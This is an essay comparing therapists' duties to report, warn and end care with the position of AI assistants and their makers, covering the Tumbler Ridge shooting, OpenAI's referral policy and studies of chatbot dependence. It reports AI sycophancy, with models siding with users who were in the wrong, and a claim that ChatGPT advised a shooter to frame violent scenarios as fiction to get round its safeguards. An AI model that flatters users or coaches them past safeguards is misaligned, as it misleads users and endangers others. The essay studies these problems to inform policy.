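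American figures are similar. In 2022, child-protection agencies looked into the cases of about 3.1 million children and found that roughly 559,000, or 18%, were victims. An unconfirmed report is not necessarily false, since investigators often lack evidence, but an official has still questioned the family about their children.

Requiring more kinds of people to report does not always help. Some states require every adult to report, not only professionals, but *Universal Mandatory Reporting Policies and the Odds of Identifying Child Physical Abuse* (Ho, Gross and Bettencourt, 2017) found no sign that this uncovered more confirmed physical abuse. An AI company that had to report what users told its assistant would be more like a neighbour reporting a rumour than a doctor who has examined the child's injuries.

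### *Tarasoff* and the duty to protect

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They questioned Poddar, thought he was rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and two months later he killed her.

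Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if the therapist concludes, or a competent therapist would have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. The court wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". Depending on the case, reasonable care might mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps.

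States have since gone in different directions.

| State | When a therapist must act | What she must or may do |
|---|---|---|
| California | A patient makes a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim | Protect the victim; telling both the victim and the police is enough |
| Illinois | Much the same | Try to tell the victim and the police, or try to get the patient into hospital |
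| Washington | A patient endangers people whom a competent therapist could foresee as victims, even if he never threatened them | Take reasonable care to protect them |
| Texas | Never: there is no duty to warn | May tell the police or medical staff |

Maya's brother-in-law is easy to identify, so in Illinois the right response from her counsellor depends on what she means by making him pay. The counsellor must act if she means to hurt him, but should probably help her if she means to report him.

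### Whether the duty prevents killings

One judge in *Tarasoff* warned that the ruling would increase violence because patients would stop confiding in therapists. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) tested this by comparing homicide rates in states that adopted different rules at different times, and found that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by 5%. Patients may have said less, or therapists may have avoided patients who frightened them.

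The estimate is hard to accept at face value. If one killer in ten had been seeing a therapist, killings by those patients would have had to rise by half for all homicides to rise by 5%. Other differences between the states could explain part of the result. Still, the study is a reason to doubt that the duty saves many lives, and its supporters have no comparable evidence that it does.

Therapists are also poor at predicting violence. In *The Accuracy of Predictions of Violence to Others* (1993), Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner followed patients from a psychiatric emergency department for six months. Of the patients clinicians had thought likely to be violent, 53% were violent, compared with 36% of similar patients who had not raised that concern. The clinicians' predictions about women were no better than chance. Maya's counsellor would therefore be basing a serious decision about her on a judgement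 that is not very reliable.

### What an assistant and its maker lack

When a counsellor reports the nephew's beatings, she can give the agency Maya's name and address, and she can ask Maya for the boy's. The company that makes an AI assistant may have only a user's email address, payment card and rough location. It might know that somebody near Chicago has a violent brother-in-law, but a social worker couldn't find the boy from that.

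A counsellor would also ask Maya what she meant, and the assistant can and should do the same. But if the company's staff read the conversation the next morning, they can't ask her and must decide from what she typed. They also have to determine whether the conversation was fiction, because many people use assistants to write crime stories or play out revenge fantasies, and a dangerous user can pretend to be doing the same. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) describes a magazine's claim that ChatGPT advised the shooter to present violent scenarios as fiction to get round its safeguards. The magazine did not describe its sources.

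Finally, nobody at the company has the counsellor's personal duty. Illinois does not list AI models or their makers as mandated reporters.

In the third week, the assistant can probably do the most good by helping Maya report the abuse herself. She knows the boy's name and where he lives, and she may have seen his injuries. The assistant can give her the hotline number, explain that she does not need proof, and help her write down what she saw and when. It should also ask whether the boy is in danger tonight. If he is, she should call 911. Maya still decides whether to report, so this approach protects the boy less reliably than a counsellor's duty to report would. But a report from Maya is much more useful to the agency than an anonymous extract from her chats, and making one might give her an alternative to revenge.

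### What automatic reports would produce

Some of these gaps might matter less if a company sent every apparent threat to the police. Suppose people have 100 million conversations a day with an assistant, and one in 100,000 contains a real threat to someone, for a total of 1,000 real threats a day. Suppose also that an automatic detector catches 95% of real threats (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 99.9% of harmless conversations (its specificity).

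The detector would flag 950 real threats and miss 50. It would also wrongly flag 0.1% of the other 99,999,000 conversations, or about 100,000. Fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. If every flag were reported automatically, police would receive more than 36 million false reports a year from one company.

Human review greatly changes the result. The table assumes that reviewers recognise 90% of the real threats that reach them. It compares careful reviewers, who dismiss 99% of the false alarms, with hurried ones, who dismiss 95%.

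| Reports per day | Real threats | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 950 | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Careful review | 855 | 1,000 | 46% |
| Hurried review | 855 | 5,000 | 15% |

Careful review removes 99,000 false alarms a day, but it also discards 95 real threats that the detector had caught. At five minutes per flag, it would also take about 8,400 hours a day, the work of some 1,200 people reading for seven hours each. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. A company with too few reviewers would probably drift from the second row of the table towards the third, or raise the detector's threshold and miss more threats.

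The results depend as much on the assumed rate of real threats as on the quality of the detector. If only one conversation in a million contained a real threat, careful reviewers would forward about 86 real threats a day along with 1,000 false alarms. A user can also mean a threat when typing it and forget it by morning, so many of the reports counted as real would concern people who were never going to act.

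### What OpenAI had seen before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educator at the local secondary school before killing herself (Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*).

OpenAI had known about her account since June 2025, when she described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. An automated system flagged the account and staff reviewed it. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relies on *Wall Street Journal* reporting. OpenAI banned the account but says the conversations did not meet its threshold for telling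 the police, "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Seek Your Sounds adds that OpenAI tries not to report too readily because a police visit to a user's home can be distressing.

She got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public. The company then contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The provincial government says that OpenAI had met its officials the day after the shooting, at a meeting arranged earlier, and had not mentioned her.

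In Illinois or California, a therapist probably would not have had to report the same conversations unless Van Rootselaar had threatened a victim whom the therapist could identify. The Washington rule might have required action. Rather than just close the file or call the police, the therapist could have asked about guns in the house, seen the client again that week and, with a teenager, perhaps involved a parent. OpenAI ended its contact with Van Rootselaar, or thought it had, and nobody else learned of the danger.

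### How OpenAI and Canada responded

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI to Ottawa. CFJC Today's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026) reports that the company brought no substantial new safety measures. Two days after the meeting, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to him setting out new measures. According to O'Leary (2026), OpenAI had already loosened its criteria so that it could make a referral even if a user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She said that under the new criteria, the company would have reported the account it banned in June. She also promised a direct contact point for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

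Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that in March Solomon also asked OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether the RCMP should see it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the procedure as of later that month. Automated systems flag a conversation, and trained staff read it in context, including the user's behaviour over time. They refer the most serious cases for deeper investigation, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones. The company tells the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. The wording of the threshold had hardly changed since June 2025, but staff could now apply it to a user who had never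 named a target. As written, this is broader than the Illinois rule for therapists.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). That is about two a day, compared with 1,855 in the worked example above. Serious threats may be much rarer than one conversation in 100,000, or OpenAI may report only the clearest of them. It is unclear which explanation is right, because OpenAI did not disclose how many referrals led the police to somebody dangerous. The company plans to publish a first safety report in early 2027. It also plans to let ChatGPT end conversations with users who fixate on violence and to temporarily pause their accounts if this keeps happening.

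In September 2026 British Columbia sued OpenAI in California for negligence. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports the province's central allegation, that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the RCMP and the company's leadership refused. No court has tested this. OpenAI wants the related suits by victims and families heard in British Columbia, arguing that many of the witnesses and records are there. If the allegation is true, a rule like the one that stops managers from blocking mandated reporters would have barred OpenAI's leadership from blocking the report.

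### Laws on reporting threats

Canadian ministers had warned that they would legislate if OpenAI did not change, and the government introduced Bill C-34 in June. As published by the Parliament of Canada, the bill would require a chatbot to break off immediately when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure somebody, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The same rule covers suicide and self-harm. A company would have to tell a new commission what criteria it uses, "if any", to decide when to notify the police, and how many times it has notified them. But the bill does not list notifying the police among the duties of chatbot services. A company with no criteria could comply by saying so, unless later regulations required more.

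British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed Bill C-34 although it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)). In September she also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI accountable (The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026)). The bill was still before Parliament in October, when the justice minister tabled a statement on how it might affect rights such as free expression and protection from unreasonable searches (Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026)).

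No American law appears to require an AI company to report a user's threat against another person. According to the California Assembly, California's PAUSE Act, the inactive bill on crisis pauses, also covered statements of intent to harm others, but only in conversations with companion chatbots. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026) would have the attorney general set up a channel for reporting AI safety incidents, which concern model failures rather than users' threats.

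American chatbot companies may voluntarily report to the authorities. Even if the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, its emergency exception lets a company disclose messages when it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. The companies are therefore in a similar position to a therapist in Texas, who may call the police but does not have to.

The nearest thing to a duty is in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires companies that host users' content to inform the authorities promptly if they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens somebody's life or safety. OpenAI publishes transparency reports under the act, but it is unsettled whether a private conversation with an assistant counts as hosted content. If it does, OpenAI may have a duty to report a threat by a user in Lyon that it does not have for Maya.

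### The duty to report child sexual abuse material

American law does require online companies to report one kind of crime. A provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit organisation. The largest companies can be fined up to $850,000 for a first knowing and wilful failure to report. OpenAI says that NCMEC reviews the reports and passes them to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, though the company says several reports can concern the same user or item.

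This system works at such a scale partly because an image can be illegal whatever the user intended. Software can match a copy against a database of known images, and a reviewer can often confirm the match in seconds. Threats can't be checked against a database in this way, because a sentence like "I'll make him pay" can be harmless or alarming depending on the conversation. The duty also doesn't apply to Maya's third week, because it covers sexual exploitation, not a father beating his son.

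One feature of the law that could still serve as a model is the clearing house. Without NCMEC, every company would have to find the right police force for each report, and every force would have to learn to interpret the reports. A similar body for threats could employ people trained in assessing violence, who might ask a local crisis team, rather than armed officers, to visit.

Congress also did not require companies to search for the material. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, and a company that searched on the government's orders might count as its agent. Courts could then throw out the evidence. But a duty that depends on knowledge gives companies a reason to look less. In 2023 Apple, which scanned relatively little, filed 267 reports, while Facebook filed almost 18 million. News Arena India makes the same point about applying *Tarasoff* to AI companies, which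 might monitor less to avoid learning of threats they would have to report.

### Whether companies should have to report threats

One argument for a duty is that OpenAI already scans conversations and has staff read the worrying ones. When those staff conclude that a user is about to kill somebody, they may be the only people who know. A therapist in that position usually has to act, and it is odd that a company with far more resources may choose not to. A voluntary policy also leaves the threshold for acting to managers, who have to consider bad publicity and angry customers and can change the threshold whenever they like.

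Opponents fear that a legal duty would turn chatbots into surveillance tools. A Canadian civil liberties group argues in an Epoch Times commentary on Bill C-34 that unclear obligations and fines of up to 3% of global revenue would push companies to act cautiously. This objection is strong against a law that punishes companies for missing a threat, because they could best protect themselves by reading and reporting more. It is weaker against a law that applies only once a trained reviewer has found a serious and imminent danger, but a company can avoid that duty by employing fewer reviewers. To prevent this, a state would have to order some monitoring itself, so no version of the rule avoids both problems.

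A duty to report could also silence people who need help. Al-Sibai reports in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* that many users were furious when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might pass threats to the police. Someone frightened by her own violent thoughts might tell nobody, and Edwards's homicide study suggests that such silence could lead to deaths. Supporters can reply that therapists' clients face the same exception to confidentiality and still talk. However, a counsellor explains the exception before the client says anything, whereas OpenAI announced its policy in the middle of a long blog post. A legal duty to report would at least need a notice that users actually see.

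Sending police to a distressed stranger carries its own risk, since people with a mental illness account for roughly a fifth of those whom American police shoot dead. In Maya's case, it could also endanger her brother-in-law's son. If the police warned her brother-in-law about her, he would learn that she had been talking about the beatings, and he might take it out on the boy. A counsellor would know about the boy and could call the child-protection agency first, but a reviewer might see only the fourth week's conversation and not know about him.

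A call to the police also might not prevent the crime. In *Tarasoff*, the psychologist called the police, and they let Poddar go. British Columbia's government says that one call to the RCMP could have stopped the shooting, and perhaps it could have.

Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, argues that companies should first publish their standards for reporting a user to the police rather than only banning them, along with the number of reports they make each year, and that government should write uniform rules if those standards prove too strict (Geist, 2026). This order is sensible because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its 200 referrals were mostly right. A count of referrals would not show that, so companies would also need to learn from the police how many users were dangerous and how many visits found nothing, and to review a sample of the cases they decided not to report. Legislators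 could then choose a threshold knowing roughly how many innocent people the police would visit for each additional warning.

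## Boundaries, conflicts of interest and ending care

A counsellor's duties about boundaries, money and ending care apply to every client, including one who only feels low. By contrast, she may go years without having to report a client or warn anyone about one. The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) sets out these duties about boundaries, money and ending care for psychologists, and the codes for counsellors and social workers are similar.

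The rule on boundaries concerns multiple relationships, in which a psychologist is also, for example, the client's employer, business partner or friend. She must avoid such a relationship if it is likely to impair her judgement or to exploit or harm the client, and she must never have sex with a current client. The code allows harmless multiple relationships, since the only psychologist in a small town may well buy her bread from a client.

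A psychologist must also refuse a professional role if her own interests, financial or otherwise, are likely to distort her work or harm the client. She must end therapy once it is reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit from it or is being harmed by it. Before ending it, she normally discusses this with the client and suggests other sources of help. A psychologist who stopped returning a client's calls would be abandoning the client.

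### One assistant in many roles

Maya's assistant helps her with spreadsheets, chats with her like a friend and listens to her at night. A counsellor who took on all these roles would risk breaching the code. A counsellor who was also Maya's friend might hold back an unwelcome truth to protect the friendship, and one who was also her boss could use what Maya said in a session against her. An assistant will not seek personal favours from Maya, but it may still hold back unwelcome truths, because companies train their models partly on which replies users like.

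The roles also blur without anyone intending it. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that emotional support from AI commonly begins during an ordinary task, and that a good experience makes people more likely to turn to AI again. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of British adults in which a third had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year. Of these, 68% had used general-purpose AI and only 5% had used a product designed for companionship.

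A company could separate the roles by keeping what Maya writes about her depression out of the assistant's memory when she asks for help with a job application. That would protect her privacy but probably wouldn't make her less attached. In experiments by Kirk and colleagues, giving the model a memory of earlier conversations mostly had no effect.

### Studies of dependence

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), an early large trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The heaviest users ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, and socialised less. But the researchers did not decide how much each person used it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The trial also had no group without AI.

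Kirk and colleagues tested cause and effect more directly. They altered an open model, Llama 3.1, to make it friendlier or more distant, and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. People with a friendlier version felt about six points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, yet their emotional and social health was no better. For every 23 people given a friendlier version instead of a distant one, about one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence. Attachment peaked at moderate friendliness, and by their measure the typical model released in 2025 was not far below that peak.

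The most direct evidence on general assistants comes from people who gave them up. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users from AI assistants, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also met more people in person. With an effect that small, a random person from the two-week group would be less lonely than a random person from the one-day group about 53% of the time. Mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly. Participants knew which group they were in, and people who couldn't bear to give up AI would not have signed up.

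This trial is important because 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Some said that during the two weeks they asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked AI. If using AI for ordinary tasks displaces human contact, a law that applies only to emotional conversations will miss part of the problem.

### Studies of flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them more than the facts justify. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also took the writer's side in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where forum readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Companies have since replaced many of these models, so current rates could be quite different.

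Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a more critical one. On a seven-point scale, the flattered group rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. When Maya talks of revenge in her fourth week, a flattering assistant could strengthen her resolve. In related experiments, neither a colder tone nor telling people that the reply came from AI reduced the effect. State laws that only require a chatbot to disclose that it is AI will therefore probably do little about flattery.

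The effects can also reach users' other relationships. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who discussed personal matters with a flattering AI rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used a neutral one (an effect of 0.20 standard deviations). The flattering AI's users spent no less time with other people. In a separate study, 500 people tried three unlabelled styles of AI, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one.

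### Who profits when Maya keeps talking

A model has no income to protect, so any financial conflict of interest is the company's. A counsellor who charges by the session also has a conflict, because she earns more if her client never gets better. Her code requires her to end the therapy despite this incentive, and her licensing board can punish her if she exploits the client.

A company that charges a flat subscription earns nothing from an extra message and has to pay for the computing. It wants Maya to renew, but it has little reason to keep her awake until three in the morning. Advertising changes this, because a longer conversation has room for more advertisements. AI News Hub's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced advertisements on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans in February 2026. OpenAI had said it would not show them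 near conversations about mental health.

Flattery is profitable under either model if users prefer it, so Cheng and colleagues think companies have little incentive to remove it. Companies do sometimes reduce it anyway. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, notes that OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had become too flattering.

### Companies as fiduciaries

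A fiduciary is legally required to put another person's interests before her own. For example, a trustee who looks after an orphan's money may not lend it to her own business, even at a fair rate of interest. In the 2010s the law professor Jack Balkin proposed that online companies should be "information fiduciaries", because users must trust them with sensitive data and can't see what they do with it. His version was looser than a trustee's duty, since companies could still make money from users' data as long as they didn't use it against them. Under his proposal, the maker of Maya's assistant could not use her messages about suicide to choose advertisements, and arguably could not train the assistant to keep her talking when this made her worse.

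In the *Harvard Law Review* in 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen set out the main objection to a duty of loyalty to users. Company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders. If a friendlier model would raise subscriptions by 5% but make users slightly lonelier, the directors' duty to shareholders would favour releasing it, while loyalty to users would forbid it.

Balkin replied that directors may not break the law to increase profits, so a statute could require companies to put users first. That resolves the formal conflict. But if a business depends on holding people's attention, a court that took loyalty seriously might have to forbid the business, and judges would be tempted to decide that loyalty requires very little. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of people the company affects. This reduces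 the conflict, but only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, so Maya could not.

Loyalty to Maya is also hard to define. A trustee can check whether the orphan's money has grown, but a loyal assistant would have to choose between the flattering replies Maya may well prefer and the blunter ones that might serve her better. A broad duty of loyalty would leave that choice to the company, so specific bans are probably more useful.

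### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the old model for most users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a student who told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option.

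On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave users 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that users could now adjust the warmth of newer models and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share equals 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

Researchers have mostly studied the reaction through public posts. Of the 1,482 posts Lai read from nine days in August 2025, about 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Wu analysed 61,846 posts up to March 2026. Of those that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship and 28% mentioned the lack of an adequate substitute. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which the share of negative posts on ChatGPT forums rose from 20% to 33% after the August change.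 However, people who join a protest are a poor sample of users, and Wu's posts came from only 6,270 accounts.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan et al., 2026) compared 30 changes to chatbots that people used for companionship. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts on Reddit increased as soon as the changes took effect. Several of these increases were larger when the company gave users little help with the transition. Except where users lost a chatbot altogether, the study included only changes that had provoked a documented backlash, so a typical update is probably less upsetting.

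Fifteen days is short notice for a planned retirement by a therapist's standards. But a therapist must also end care that does harm, and Michael Lines blames GPT-4o for his suicide attempt. OpenAI has said that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance. Retiring GPT-4o may therefore have been right even for some of the people who minded most. The weakness was in how OpenAI retired it, since every user got the same announcement and no clinician considered who might be in danger. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that in October supporters were still asking OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers a computer needs to run it. Supporters could then keep GPT-4o for good, but OpenAI could no longer watch for users at risk.

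A rule against emotional dependence can lead companies to abandon users. Since 15 July 2026, China has forbidden human-like AI services to pander to users excessively or to induce emotional dependence that damages users' real relationships. On the same day, at least two large platforms removed the companions users had built. *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (姜, 2026) describes a graduate student who saw the notice 12 days earlier. She could not transfer any of her conversations because someone else had created the character.

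Banning an account, as OpenAI did with Jesse Van Rootselaar's, can end the relationship with no notice at all.

### What a rule can settle

Legislators could turn parts of all these duties into rules for products. The table sets possible rules beside the decisions they would leave open.

| Therapist's duty | Possible product rule | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid harmful multiple relationships | Keep mental-health conversations out of unrelated tasks unless the user asks | Whether a friendly tone is helping Maya or making her dependent |
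| Put the client first | No advertising based on signs of distress; published tests for flattery | Whether she needs comfort or contradiction tonight |
| Do not abandon the client | 90 days' notice, a copy of chats and memories, and a period when both models run | Who needs a call from a person before the change |
| End therapy that no longer helps | Prompts to contact other people after frequent use | Whether she should stop |

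The advertising rule is the easiest to enforce, because a company can show an inspector which data its advertising system uses. Utah already limits advertising in mental-health chatbots. A notice rule has some experimental support. Do and colleagues cite a study in which warning people before an AI interaction ended reduced their sense of loss, particularly among those who were more attached. The notice rule would need an exception for a model that turned out to be dangerous, and companies might overuse that exception.

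To check for flattery, a regulator could require companies to publish how often their models side with people whom human judges consider in the wrong. The regulator would have to keep changing the test cases, because a company could train its model to pass a known set.

Prompts to seek other people are easy to add, but they may not achieve much. California already requires companion chatbots to remind children every three hours to take a break. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, blocking AI assistants for two weeks reduced loneliness only slightly, and a line of text would probably do less. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) proposes designing the ending itself to direct users towards human connection, and reports that no major platform had deliberately done so.

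A rule for when therapy should end is much harder to write. Suppose that after six months Maya still writes to the assistant every night about the same low mood. It may have become a substitute for treatment and friends, or it may be what gets her to work each morning, and her chat log could look much the same either way. A counsellor would compare Maya's progress with the goals they had agreed, and ask about her sleep and whether she still saw her sister. The counsellor might then move to fortnightly sessions and see how Maya coped before stopping altogether. An assistant could ask the same questions, but nobody would be responsible for noticing if it stopped too soon.

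A company could give these decisions to clinicians, with users' consent. If 1% of a million users wrote as often as Maya and each needed an hour of a clinician's time a month, the company would need about 70 full-time clinicians. For 100 million users it would need about 7,000, recruited from a profession that already has too few people.
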